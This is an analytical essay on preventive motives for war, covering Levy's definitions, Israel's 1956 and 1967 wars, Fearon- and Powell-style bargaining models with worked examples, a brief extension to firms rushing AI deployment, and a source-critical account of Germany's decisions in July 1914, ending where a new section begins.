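# Preventive motives: whether an expected loss of power drives states and firms to risky action

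## What a preventive motive is and how to recognise one

A preventive motive is a reason to take a risk now because one expects to be weaker relative to a rival later. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, said in 1912: "I believe a war to be unavoidable and: the sooner the better." The political scientist Jack Levy quotes the remark in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), and also cites Frederick the Great, who began the Seven Years' War convinced that war was coming anyway. Anyone with a rival can reason this way, including a company that expects to lose its market or an AI developer that expects a competitor to pull ahead. It is harder to tell how often this reasoning leads to risky action, because leaders who expect decline can respond in other ways, and those who start wars usually have other reasons too.

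Power here means what one actor can do to another, or withhold from it, relative to what the other can do in return. A country can grow richer and better armed every year and still be the declining state if its rival, the rising state, grows faster. The power shift between them may be gradual, as when one economy outgrows another, or sudden. A sudden shift that comes from reaching a single milestone, such as acquiring a nuclear weapon, is called a threshold shift.

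Levy's *Preventive War* (2011) lists what the leaders of a declining state fear: less leverage in later bargaining, demands that grow with the rival's strength, and perhaps a war on worse terms. The rising state's promises do little to calm them, because it cannot bind itself to keep a deal once it is stronger (theorists call this the commitment problem). A preventive war is one caused mainly by the preventive motive of the side that starts it. A preventive strike is a limited attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a particular capability. A strike can turn into a war if the target hits back, and Levy presumes that attackers consider this beforehand.

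### Narrow and wide definitions

Levy defines preventive war narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. This excludes responding to a rival's growth with new weapons, allies, covert operations or economic reform, although the aim is the same. It also excludes attacks meant to rescue a government's prestige.

Jonathan Renshon would count the second of these governments as acting preventively. In his 2006 book on the psychology of leaders who choose war, he defines prevention as action to forestall a grave threat to national security, which can include a loss of status. The historian Paul Schroeder broadens the idea differently. He keeps the better-now-than-later reasoning and the use of force, but argues that some states have gone to war mainly to restore an international order they saw breaking down.

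Levy objects that both versions put too many causes under one word. He is probably right if the aim is to count cases. Nearly every government that starts a war describes a grave threat, so Renshon's wording could let in a large share of all wars, and the count would no longer measure the effect of expected decline. Schroeder's version includes wars that the narrow one misses, in which no single rival is overtaking anyone, but those wars bear on a different question. The word "military" does make the narrow definition too restrictive. Levy notes that Japan was most troubled in 1941 by its shortage of resources and its inability to keep up with the American economy. It therefore makes sense to count the power to withhold resources as well as military power.

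Fritz Fischer, the historian of Germany's aims in the First World War, set a stricter condition, that the target must really have intended to attack within a few years. Levy rejects this condition because a motive depends on what decision-makers believe, and a mistaken forecast can lead them to war as easily as a correct one.

Levy also prefers to speak of a preventive motivation rather than treat preventive war as a type of war. The label combines a cause and its effect in one term, although most wars have several causes. It is also unclear how strong the motive must be for a war to count as preventive. If the motive had to be sufficient for war, Levy can think of no case that qualifies. If it only had to be necessary, the label would mislead whenever other conditions were also necessary, as he argues they were for Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956. He still uses "preventive war" as shorthand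 when the motive is the primary cause. But it is more useful to ask how much expected decline contributed to a given war, which can be anything from nothing to nearly everything.

### Motives that look similar

People most often confuse prevention with preemption, which means striking first because one believes an enemy attack is imminent. A leader who preempts wants the advantage of striking first but would mostly prefer no war at all. A leader with a preventive motive wants a war soon because he expects a worse one later, though the enemy may have no plan to attack. He may still let the enemy move first. In July 1914, German leaders wanted a war with Russia but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. The two motives become harder to tell apart as the time left to act shrinks. Levy treats the expected formation of a hostile coalition as a borderline case, since the more certain it is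 to form, the closer the situation comes to preemption.

Opportunism needs only a window, a period in which leaders think that acting will bring fewer losses or be more likely to succeed than it would later. An opportunist may attack because the rival's army is busy elsewhere this year, without fearing for his own position. Levy criticises Richard Ned Lebow's comparative work on crises on this point, because its windows come more from a favourable balance at the time than from fear of a coming loss. A state may also attack for gain, such as land or tribute, even if its power is steady or growing, and it would want that gain whatever it forecast. A rough way to separate these motives from prevention is to ask whether the leaders would still have attacked if they had expected the balance to stay the same.

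Deterrence tries to dissuade a rival from attacking by threatening harm that would outweigh what it could gain. A state that relies on deterrence can let a rival arm, as the United States eventually let the Soviet Union and then China build nuclear weapons. Preventive force instead tries to remove the rival's military capability. Attacking one rival might deter others from arming, or might lead them to arm faster. When Levy wrote in 2011, nobody had yet investigated under what conditions each happens.

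### Israel in 1956 and 1967

In September 1955 Egypt concluded a large arms deal with Czechoslovakia, and in October 1956 Israel attacked Egypt. Levy sees a preventive motive in the attack. Israeli leaders believed that a "second round" of war was inevitable, and by his account they had failed to get arms from France or the United States. Israeli politicians discussed the idea of preventive war openly. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Centrist Leader Does Not Rule Out Preventive War by Israel* reported at the time that Peretz Bernstein, head of the General Zionist party, had written that Israel could not exclude one. Until then only the Herut party had called for a preventive war before the Czech deliveries upset the balance.

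In *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win*, Guy Laron (2009) complicates this reading with archival evidence that Egypt's army was struggling to absorb the new weapons and that Israeli analysts still judged it no match for Israel's. This is strong evidence against the view that Israel feared an impending attack. It is weaker evidence against a preventive motive, which is a reason to attack an enemy that is weak now but may become strong later. Evidence that the analysts expected Egypt to stay weak would count against that motive much more strongly.

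*The Domestic Sources of Israel's Decision to Launch the 1956 Sinai Campaign* (2015) complicates the preventive explanation by giving domestic causes as much weight as external ones. Mass immigration had caused a severe economic crisis, which led to a coalition between David Ben-Gurion, his party's bosses and the army, each of whom saw a war as a way to advance their own aims. The article dates the coalition's formation to 1953–1956, so it began before anyone in Israel knew of the Czech arms.

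In June 1967 Israel struck Egyptian airfields while Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai. International law textbooks usually present this as the classic case of justifiable preemption, as an essay on the History News Network notes, and in 1987 Levy classed it as preemptive. On that view, Israel's leaders feared an imminent attack in 1967, whereas in 1956 they had feared the Egyptian army's future strength.

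Israeli leaders may not have believed that an Egyptian attack was imminent when they went to war in 1967. Menachem Begin, who had joined the cabinet the week before the war, said in a speech as prime minister on 8 August 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove that President Nasser was about to attack. "We must be honest with ourselves," he said. "We decided to attack him." The journal New Politics reports that on 1 June 1967 the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told the American defence secretary that Israel and the United States assessed the military situation in the same way. It cites this as a sign that Israeli officials did not expect an imminent attack.

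Begin had a reason to call the 1967 war a war of choice, because he was defending his invasion of Lebanon as one and the precedent made it look more respectable. In the same speech he attributed the 1956 war to raids by the fedayeen, Palestinian guerrillas, although his own party, Herut, was the one calling for preventive war at the time. Even if Begin was right about 1967, that would make the war look less like preemption without showing that it was preventive. A state can choose war without expecting to decline, so someone would still have to show that Israel's leaders thought waiting would leave them weaker against Egypt.

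### Why governments say "preemptive"

The law gives governments a strong reason to present a preventive attack as a preemptive one. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, and lawyers who extend it to an attack that has not yet begun have traditionally required that attack to be imminent. The legal scholar Chris Gevers explained in the Mail & Guardian's *Khamenei killing puts limits of self-defence under UN Charter to the test* (2026) that dangerous capabilities do not meet this requirement. The stigma attached to preventive war gives governments another reason. President Truman called preventive wars "weapons of dictators". *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005) places the phrase in the early Cold War, when American leaders were facing a Soviet bomb.

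The American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 is a recent example. Reuters (2026) reported that Israel's defence minister called it pre-emptive. Two days later Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, told reporters that the threat had been imminent because Israel was about to attack Iran and Iran would then have hit American forces. He also said that the operation "needed to happen" no matter what, according to ABC News' *Rubio says US struck Iran fearing it would retaliate for Israeli attack* (2026). He said the same day that within a year or a year and a half, Iran would have had so many short-range missiles and drones that nobody could have acted against it. This last reason is preventive because it concerns a balance of power at least a year away and would have applied even if Israel had not been planning an attack.

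*Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026), a legal analysis in Just Security, suggests a domestic reason for the wording. The administration had attacked without asking Congress, and a claim of imminent threat might excuse that. The analysis considers the claim legally hopeless because the two countries had planned the first strike together for months, and a state cannot preempt retaliation for an attack it is party to.

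In 2002, the George W. Bush administration's National Security Strategy proposed adapting the concept of imminent threat to new kinds of adversary. The introduction to *Preemptive and Preventive War*, a taxonomy of the two terms, opens with a line by the historian John Lewis Gaddis that counts the old distinction between preemption and prevention among the casualties of September 11. A few writers defend preventive war and call it that. The strategist Colin Gray, in a study for the American Strategic Studies Institute, concluded that it has a place in American strategy, though only very occasionally.

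A government may also falsely claim a preventive motive. Levy warns that it may start a purely aggressive war and then justify it by saying that an adversary was rising fast and war was inevitable. Governments with different motives may also behave identically, so historians can tell them apart only by finding out what the decision-makers actually wanted.

### When the motive is strong

Levy's hypotheses suggest looking at how large, lasting and fast leaders expect a shift in power to be. The larger the expected shift, the more the declining state would later have to concede to avoid war, and the stronger its motive to fight now. The motive is also stronger when leaders expect the shift to last. Begin argued that France should have attacked Germany in 1936, but British leaders at the time expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, and Levy regards that expectation as the critical factor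 in their choice of appeasement. Speed matters because leaders who cannot tell how far a rival will rise treat the pace of its rise as a clue, and because a fast shift leaves them less time to try anything else.

A preventive motive depends on the rival's intentions as well as its capabilities. The motive is stronger when leaders expect the rival to exploit its strength, for instance because of a long rivalry or an unsettled border. It is weaker when they have alternatives, which can be allies, arms they make or get from a supplier, or an economic recovery. None of these is certain to work. In 1987 Levy suspected that great powers hesitate to entrust their long-term security to allies, because alliances may not last, while rebuilding an industrial base takes years that a fast-declining state may not have.

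A state has a stronger preventive motive when it has a good chance of winning now with small losses. This is why weak states seldom attack stronger rivals whose lead is growing (Japan in 1941 is the well-known exception). But Levy notes, only in a footnote, that a state overwhelmingly stronger than a growing rival has less reason to hurry because it faces no immediate threat. The benefit of a preventive strike may also be too brief to justify the risk if the target can rebuild in a few years.

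Bismarck argued against this reasoning, comparing preventive war to suicide for fear of death. In his memoirs, which The National Interest's *Preventive Wars* quotes, he considered whether to start early a war that would probably come sooner or later, and concluded that nobody can see far enough ahead. The harm from attacking begins at once, while the danger may never arrive. Politicians also have a reason to wait because they can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. However, Levy cites psychological evidence that people accept more risk when they face losses. He describes the literature as a set of separate hypotheses more than a developed theory. The hypotheses predict the direction of each factor's effect, but not how much a fast shift in power makes up for a poor chance of victory.

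### Four tests

A case for the preventive motive in any particular decision has to meet four tests.

1. The actor forecast a decline. People in authority expected to lose power relative to an identifiable rival, and the evidence for this dates from before the decision.
2. The forecast came up in the decision. Those who decided gave it as a reason, preferably in private, where they had less need of a respectable one.
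3. The decision-makers weighed alternatives, such as allies, rearmament or a settlement, and rejected them.
4. No other motive suffices by itself. Without the expected decline, the remaining reasons would probably not have produced the same action at the same time.

Moltke's sentence is not enough on its own to show a preventive motive. He thought war was coming and wanted it soon, but he did not say there why later would be worse. The evidence on the Israeli attack of 1956 is stronger for the first and third tests, since there was at least alarm over the Czech deal and a search for arms, but the domestic coalition makes the fourth test harder to meet. Other cases will probably have the same problem. Levy points out that the same economic decline can weaken a country's army and make its rulers insecure at home, so a preventive motive and a wish to distract the public may well occur together.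 The fourth test does not require the preventive motive to be the whole explanation, and Levy thinks it never is.

### From states to firms

Levy's definition excludes firms because they have no armies, but the same reasoning applies to them. A firm may expect a rival to take its customers or its technical lead, and may judge that a gamble now is better than a weak position later. The gamble is usually to move faster. For AI, the most important form is rushed deployment, which means releasing a product or system earlier, or with less testing, than the firm would have chosen without a rival. Unlike a preventive strike, rushed deployment leaves the rival's capabilities intact. The firm is trying to take a position before the rival can, and much of the risk may fall on its customers or the public.

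The first three tests need little change for firms. Internal forecasts and board papers replace cabinet minutes, and the alternatives include a partnership, a narrower market or waiting. The fourth test is harder for firms to pass than for states, because companies often hurry for ordinary reasons. Being early earns money even for a firm that expects to keep its lead, and a firm that brings a launch forward because a competitor's product comes out next week is closer to preemption. Haste by itself is therefore weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from comparing what the firm did with what it would have done if it had faced the same rival but expected to hold its position.

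## When expected decline makes war rational: the bargaining models

War kills people and uses up money on both sides, and it often destroys part of what they are fighting over. If two governments can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on that outcome in advance and avoid these losses. Suppose they dispute a territory, one of them has a 40 per cent chance of winning all of it, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of its value by fighting. Both would then rather accept any split that gives the weaker side between 30 and 50 per cent than go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) considers why states fight when such deals exist to be the central puzzle about war, and objects that most accounts of preventive war ignore it. They do not explain why a rising state, which does not want to be attacked while it is still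 weak, fails to offer enough to make an attack pointless.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might miss such a deal. The first is that a government may know things about its own strength or resolve that it cannot convincingly reveal, because weak states gain from bluffing and rivals therefore discount what any state says about itself. The second is the commitment problem, which can block a deal even when both sides have all the information they need, and expected decline can lead to war through this second problem.

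Bluffing and ignorance cannot explain every war. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that if they did, war should become less likely as the two sides learn more about each other. British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made him increasingly large concessions. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became surer of his aims and less willing to make concessions.

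### The promise a rising state cannot make

In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize that yields benefits every year. Each year the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is p1 in the first year and a higher chance, p2, in every later year. Both states know these chances and each other's aims, and neither wants to fight for its own sake.

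To avoid an attack this year, the rising state can give up at most what it has this year. It would also have to promise to be moderate later, and nobody would believe it. Both governments can foresee that the declining state will be weaker next year and will accept worse terms to avoid a war, and that the rising state will demand those terms despite its promise. If the concessions possible this year are too small to make up for the later losses, the declining state does better to attack.

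Fearon concludes that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect the rival ever to attack. He adds that the declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept larger demands, the rising state could not exploit its new strength, and the declining state would have no reason to fight now.

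### Fearon's condition

Let the prize be worth 1 a year. A benefit next year is worth δ times the same benefit today, where the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures patience. Owning the prize forever is then worth 1/(1 − δ). Let c be the declining state's cost of war in the same units.

1. If the declining state fights this year, it wins the prize with probability 1 − p1 and pays the cost. Fighting is worth (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c.
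2. If it waits, fighting next year will be worth only (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c. The rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking that war, which is a share of p2 + c(1 − δ) every year.
3. The most the rising state can offer for waiting is the whole of this year's prize. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c].
4. The declining state attacks if fighting is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and cancelling terms gives Fearon's condition:

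δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

If δ = 0.9 and c = 1, war costs the declining state one year's value of the prize, and the whole prize is worth 10. If the rising state's chance of winning will increase from 0.40 to 0.60, the left side is 0.14 and the right side is 0.01, so there is war. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state will demand 70 per cent of the prize from next year on. The remaining 30 per cent is worth 2.7 today, so waiting is worth only 3.7 even if the declining state gets the whole prize this year.

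If the rising state also loses 1 by fighting, it can expect 3 from the war. Both states would do better with a permanent 40–60 split, which would give the rising state 4 and the declining state 6. But the declining state could not trust the rising state to keep to 40 per cent once it could get 70.

If its chance will rise only to 0.45, the left side of the condition falls to 0.005 and the two states make a deal. Waiting is then worth up to 5.05, slightly more than fighting. The rising state still has to give up 95 per cent of the prize in the first year.

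The cost of war matters less than one might expect, because a state that dreads war this year will also dread it next year, and the rising state will then ask for more. For the larger shift, the declining state keeps the peace once c exceeds 5, half the value of the prize. Fearon's condition seems to imply that c would have to exceed 14, more than the whole prize is worth, but the formula assumes that next year's demand is no larger than the whole prize, which holds here only up to c = 4. Above that, the rising state will take everything next year, and a higher cost of war cannot make waiting any worse. Waiting is then worth 1 and fighting 6 − c, so the two are equal at c = 5.

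The starting point matters too. With the same costs, a rise from 0.05 to 0.10 leads to war, but a rise from 0.40 to 0.45 does not. Against a very weak rival, the declining state could expect to win nearly the whole prize by fighting, so owning all of it for a year is little compensation. This seems to contradict Levy's remark that an overwhelmingly stronger state has less reason to hurry. Levy is probably right when the rival grows slowly and the stronger state can attack later at similar odds, but a sudden shift removes that option.

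### Fast shifts and slow ones

Powell generalises the result. Each side can secure some amount by fighting, and because war is wasteful, the two amounts add up to less than the prize, leaving a surplus that peace preserves. War follows if the amount the rising state can secure by fighting grows by more than this surplus from one period to the next.

Powell also measures the losses from war differently, as the share s of the prize that fighting destroys. For very patient states, the rising state's chance of winning then has to jump by more than s/(1 − s) to cause war. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a jump of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a third, the jump has to exceed 50 points, and if half, no jump is large enough.

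Speed matters because a rising state can compensate the declining state for a slow shift as it happens. In the worked example, a 20-point rise in one year leads to war. If the rising state gains the same 20 points in equal steps over four years, Fearon's condition for war is not met in any year, and the two states can make a deal each time.

The outcome also depends on which state makes the offers. In Fearon's model the rising state makes them, and it takes the whole surplus next year. In Powell's version the declining state makes them, and it offers the rising state only what that state could get by fighting. If war costs each side 1, each state gets half the prize from next year on. Waiting is then worth up to 5.5 to the declining state, so it no longer attacks over the 20-point shift. Two pairs of states with the same armies and the same forecasts can therefore end up differently because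 the declining state has more bargaining power in one pair than in the other.

Powell finds the same mechanism in preemption. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and if striking first is a large advantage, this amounts to a sudden loss of power. Preventive and preemptive motives are therefore mathematically indistinguishable.

Colin Krainin (2015) shows that slow shifts can also cause war if they last long enough, though the war may come only after a delay. Suppose war would destroy a tenth of the prize, both states value next year almost as much as this one (δ = 0.99), and the rising state's chance of winning grows by three points a year for ten years, from 0.40 to 0.70. No single year's change is large enough to meet Powell's condition. But attacking at the start is worth 54 to the declining state, while staying at peace for the whole decade is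 worth at most 43, so peace must break down at some point, though not necessarily in the first year. Krainin uses this result to connect the bargaining models with power transition theory, an older school that links major wars to one great power slowly overtaking another.

### When the rival chooses to grow stronger

In Fearon's model, power shifts on its own, as when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts instead come from a government's decision to invest in its military. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* illustrates the difference with three American rivals. In the 1980s the Japanese and German economies grew fast relative to the American one, but neither country built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never saw them as security threats. Iran was not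 catching up economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have made it safe from an American invasion for the first time.

A government that can choose whether to arm can be deterred from arming. If its rival can see the programme and would attack before it is finished, starting it only brings on a war. Debs and Monteiro show that when the decision to arm is perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war is enough to keep the peace.

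Peace is less secure if a state can hide its weapons programme, because it may hope to finish the weapon before its rival finds out. If the rival never attacked without proof, the state would be tempted to arm in secret because doing so would be safe. If the rival always attacked, the state would gain nothing by holding back. So in the model the state sometimes arms, and the rival sometimes attacks on suspicion. The rival can therefore attack a state that has no programme, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

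In this account, war occurs only when there is uncertainty as well as a commitment problem. The result holds only if the rival can attack without unacceptable harm to itself once it sees the programme. A target that can defend itself well, or hit back hard, may build the weapon openly.

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, start from a different uncertainty, which is how close a known weapons programme is to success. They point out that the United States knew about the Soviet nuclear programme, and Egypt about the Israeli one, long before either succeeded, but outsiders did not know how far each had got. In their model, each state has some chance of acquiring a new weapon in every period, and war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. Because governments act on what they expect, they may attack when no shift was coming or hold back before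 a large one.

Whether the declining state attacks depends heavily on how likely the shift is. Suppose the jump from 0.40 to 0.60 in the worked example is no longer certain but has a fixed chance of happening each year. The declining state then attacks only if that chance is above about 28 per cent. Below that, the rising state can offer enough to make waiting another year worthwhile.

Bas and Coe use this reasoning to explain why the United States let the Soviet Union build the bomb. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note: "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand—drop one on Stalin". He did not act on it, and three years later the Soviets tested a bomb. Bas and Coe think the Americans held back partly because they expected the Soviets to need much longer, though they say only that there is some evidence for this. Others attribute the restraint to moral objections, which fits Truman's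 public condemnation of preventive war, or to a lack of military readiness. A mistaken forecast does not rule out these explanations.

Bas and Coe's model also allows a motive for war that Fearon's excludes. In Fearon's model only one state gains power, and once it has, there is nothing left to fight over. If either side can get new weapons, later shifts in power may cause later wars, and a state may reasonably fight now because it expects to have to fight anyway. Bas and Coe apply this to the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand, when Maori tribes that had just obtained guns tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none but might get them from any European ship.

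Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state with imperfect intelligence about its rival's nuclear programme. Unless the two reach a deal, the state waits and attacks when it thinks the weapon is nearly ready. Because the state can misjudge progress, it may attack a programme that was nowhere near success, or be surprised by a finished weapon. Once the rival has the weapon, the reason for war disappears. Bas and Coe prove in the appendix that the two sides then always reach a settlement that reflects the new balance of power.

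### What the models leave out

All these results depend on simplifying assumptions. Fearon measures power by the chance of winning a war, but one of his examples fits this measure poorly. He argues that the United States fought the 1991 Gulf War to stop Iraq from gaining a hold over the oil supply, even though Iraq would never have invaded America. Iraq could have used that hold to withhold oil, but it would hardly have changed the odds in a war between the two countries. The argument still works if power includes economic leverage. But a state can lose economic leverage while gaining military strength, and we cannot tell from a single number whether its leaders would see that as decline.

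The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Powell gives an example in which two states would keep the peace if each were a single decision-maker, but the faction ruling one state chooses war because victory would improve its chances of staying in power. An outsider who saw only the attack could mistake this for a preventive motive. The coalition behind Israel's 1956 campaign raises the same difficulty.

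In most of these models, war settles the dispute permanently, which makes fighting more attractive than it often is in reality. A defeated state may rearm, and a bombed programme may start again. If any victory in the worked example, now or later, gave the winner the prize for only five years before bargaining resumed, the 20-point shift would no longer cause war. It still would if victory lasted six years. Bas and Coe leave limited strikes out of their 2012 model for simplicity. They note that a strike would probably be less destructive than a full war but might have to be repeated.

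Most models also assume that armies cost nothing to maintain. Powell drops this assumption and finds another reason for war. A state that could deter its rival indefinitely may still attack so that it can stop paying for deterrence. In 1953 President Eisenhower, who apparently believed that deterrence would work, wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanent readiness might drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. A leader with this worry may argue for war "now rather than later" in much the same words as one who expects a rival to overtake his country.

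The two states in Fearon's model have no allies and nobody to enforce their agreements. A third party strong enough to guarantee a deal would solve the commitment problem if both sides trusted it to act years later. But outsiders may also join the war or take advantage of an exhausted winner, and then estimating p1 and p2 requires guessing what several governments will do instead of one.

The models also assume that the declining state knows its rival's aims conflict with its own. *Hedging for Better Bets* drops this assumption. In its model, a declining state unsure of the rival's aims can respond with limited containment, which reduces what a hostile rival gains by pretending to be cooperative. Cooperation then becomes better evidence of good intentions, and the declining state can avoid war even when the power shift is large. This is the most hopeful of the results, but it does not help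 a state that already knows its rival is hostile.

### Trading away the source of the shift

Perhaps the most important assumption is that the rising state cannot give up its future strength. Fearon notes that it may have good reason to do so, because this could save it from attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did.

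Land is the easiest source of power to trade, but trading it can create a new commitment problem. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the advantage to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's that such demands never lead to war if each small piece of land changes the military balance only slightly. War becomes possible if one piece, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance abruptly. When Powell assumes that war destroys a fixed share s of the prize, the jump has to be at least s/(1 − s).

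A nuclear weapon is more like the mountain pass, since half a bomb gives a state little power. Bas and Coe (2012) argue that neither concessions nor extra arms can compensate for a technology this important. If the rising state gives its rival land beforehand, that does not stop the weapon from arriving, so the rival would soon demand more. After the weapon arrives, the rival can no longer get anything by threatening war.

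The state could instead agree to stop the programme. In separate work, Bas and Coe find that such deals are possible only if a costly conflict would otherwise occur. Deals are most likely when the programme has barely begun or when outsiders believe it is nearly finished. A late deal has to be more generous, and the threat of immediate attack enforces it, while an early deal relies on sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse an early one and keep building. So even when the two sides can bargain over the source of the power shift, the prospect of a deal can bring them closer to war.

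### How much the models can explain

In the models, expected decline can be enough to cause war between rational governments that dislike fighting and understand each other well. Levy could think of no actual war for which the preventive motive was sufficient. Both claims can be true because the models hold fixed, or leave out, much of what matters in real crises. Fearon himself thinks that in practice the motive probably makes leaders more willing to risk a war that also has other causes.

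We need historical evidence to know how often this happens, because the model does not show it. Fearon believes that preventive motives are common, and in support he quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote, perhaps rightly, that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. His argument is more persuasive for wars that arise from uncertainty than for wars over a known power shift, where Fearon's condition yields a definite prediction. But making that prediction requires knowing the odds of victory, the cost of war and the leaders' patience. In the worked example, raising p2 from 0.45 to 0.46 turns the deal into a war, and no general staff can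 forecast its chances that precisely.

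## Germany in July 1914

In 1914 the German general staff expected that by about 1917 Germany would be unable to win a war against both Russia and France. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. On 5 and 6 July Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if Russia intervened (the "blank cheque"), and on 1 August it declared war on Russia. Political scientists often treat this as the model case of preventive war. An unusual number of private papers survive from it, though some of the most quoted are weaker evidence than they seem.

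### What the soldiers feared about 1917

Russia had lost a war to Japan in 1905 but recovered quickly. In the summer of 1914 it adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by more than a third by 1917, and it was using French loans to build railways towards the German border. German military leaders were still confident, as Levy points out, that for years to come they could win a war against Russia alone.

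German leaders' worry came from the Schlieffen Plan, their plan for a war on two fronts. It sent nearly the whole army against France first and relied on Russia taking weeks to assemble its forces. Moran (2002), in *Preventive War and the Crisis of July, 1914*, explains that the faster Russia could mobilise, the less time Germany would have to defeat France. Moltke, the chief of the general staff, thought that in two or three years Russia's railways would be good enough to thwart the plan.

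Germany's expected decline depended partly on how it meant to fight. In 1913 the general staff stopped updating its alternative plan, which put the main attack in the east. Moran argues that no government in Europe wanted war with Germany in 1914, that Berlin knew this, and that the soldiers feared losing their freedom to take the offensive. Germany was going to lose much of its power to attack its neighbours but probably less of its power to resist them, so it might still have been very hard to beat in 1917 if it had stood on the defensive.

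### The documents and their reliability

Moltke's remark that war was inevitable, "the sooner, the better", comes from a private meeting on 8 December 1912. Britain had just told Germany that it would help France if Germany attacked, and the Kaiser summoned Moltke and his senior admirals. Müller, the head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet, gives an account of the meeting in his diary entry, *The “War Council” (December 1912)*. According to Müller, Admiral Tirpitz wanted to put off a major war for a year and a half. Moltke replied with a preventive argument, that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany was short of money and its opponents could arm faster.

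However, the meeting did not decide on war. Müller complained that it had almost no results, and noted that Moltke had not gone on to propose an ultimatum to Russia or France. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was not there. Some historians point out that the year and a half Tirpitz had asked for ended in June 1914, the month in which the navy opened the widened Kiel Canal to its largest ships. But the crisis began when it did because of the assassination in Sarajevo, and nobody has found a document that links German policy between the meeting and the crisis to such a timetable.

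In the spring of 1914 Moltke tried to persuade the civilian leadership to start a preventive war. He spoke to Gottlieb von Jagow, the head of the foreign office, on a car journey from Potsdam to Berlin, which the Landeszentrale für politische Bildung Thüringen, a German civic education agency, dates to 20 May. Moltke told him there was "no alternative to waging a preventive war" while Germany could still more or less pass the test, in the translation given in Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial*. Manfried Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* also reports this advice, and contrasts Moltke's view with that of the Kaiser and the political leadership.

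We know of the conversation from Jagow, who wrote it down later and recalled that he had refused. After the defeat he had a reason to blame the soldiers. But Moltke had said much the same in 1912, so the words Jagow attributes to him are believable. Jagow's refusal is harder to check, though some independent evidence suggests that the civilians were reluctant. On 4 June 1914 the Bavarian envoy in Berlin, Count Lerchenfeld, reported a conversation in which Bethmann said that 1905 would have offered the best chances for a preventive war, but that the Kaiser had not waged one and would not.

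Six weeks later Jagow used Moltke's forecast himself, in a letter of 18 July to Prince Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London, who had criticised the support for Austria. Jagow wrote that in a few years Russia would be ready to fight, with its Baltic fleet and strategic railways complete. It would then crush Germany by weight of numbers, while Germany's own side grew weaker. He said he did not want a preventive war, but Germany must not shrink from a fight if one came. Nobody disputes that the letter is genuine, and Jagow wrote it before he could know how the crisis would end. But he was trying to win over a critic, so he may have chosen the arguments he thought would work best.

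Bethmann came closest to admitting a preventive motive in 1918, after he had lost office. The liberal politician Conrad Haussmann recorded him as saying that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense". He explained that war would otherwise have come two years later on worse terms, and that the generals had said they could still fight in 1914 without being defeated. This is poor evidence of what he thought in July 1914, especially because it shifts some of the blame onto the generals.

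The historian Holger Afflerbach notes that Chancellor Bethmann's own papers no longer exist, so historians rely on his assistant, Kurt Riezler, for evidence of his thinking at the time. In Riezler's diary for July 1914, Bethmann describes Russia's growth as a nightmare that weighs more and more heavily on Germany. He thinks the crisis will lead either to a war that Germany has some prospect of winning or to a split between Russia, France and Britain.

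The original July entries in Riezler's diary have not survived (encyclopedia *1914-1918-online*). According to the Leo Baeck Institute's *Meine liebe Käthe*, Riezler's brother destroyed the pre-war volumes in the 1950s, and Riezler had probably rewritten key July entries after the event. Fritz Fischer accused the diary's editor of selecting passages that put Germany in a good light. Sösemann's *Die 'Juli-Krise' im Riezler-Tagebuch* (2014) provides a critical edition of the entries from 7 July to 15 August. Historians can check these entries against the letters Riezler wrote to his fiancée that summer.

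The case for a preventive motive does not depend on the diary, since Jagow's letter shows that the fear of Russia's growth had reached the foreign office. But the diary is the best evidence that Bethmann compared a war with a diplomatic victory and was prepared to accept either.

### From the blank cheque to the declaration of war

German leaders clearly expected their country's power to decline, which meets one of the four tests for a preventive motive. It is less clear that this expectation drove their decisions.

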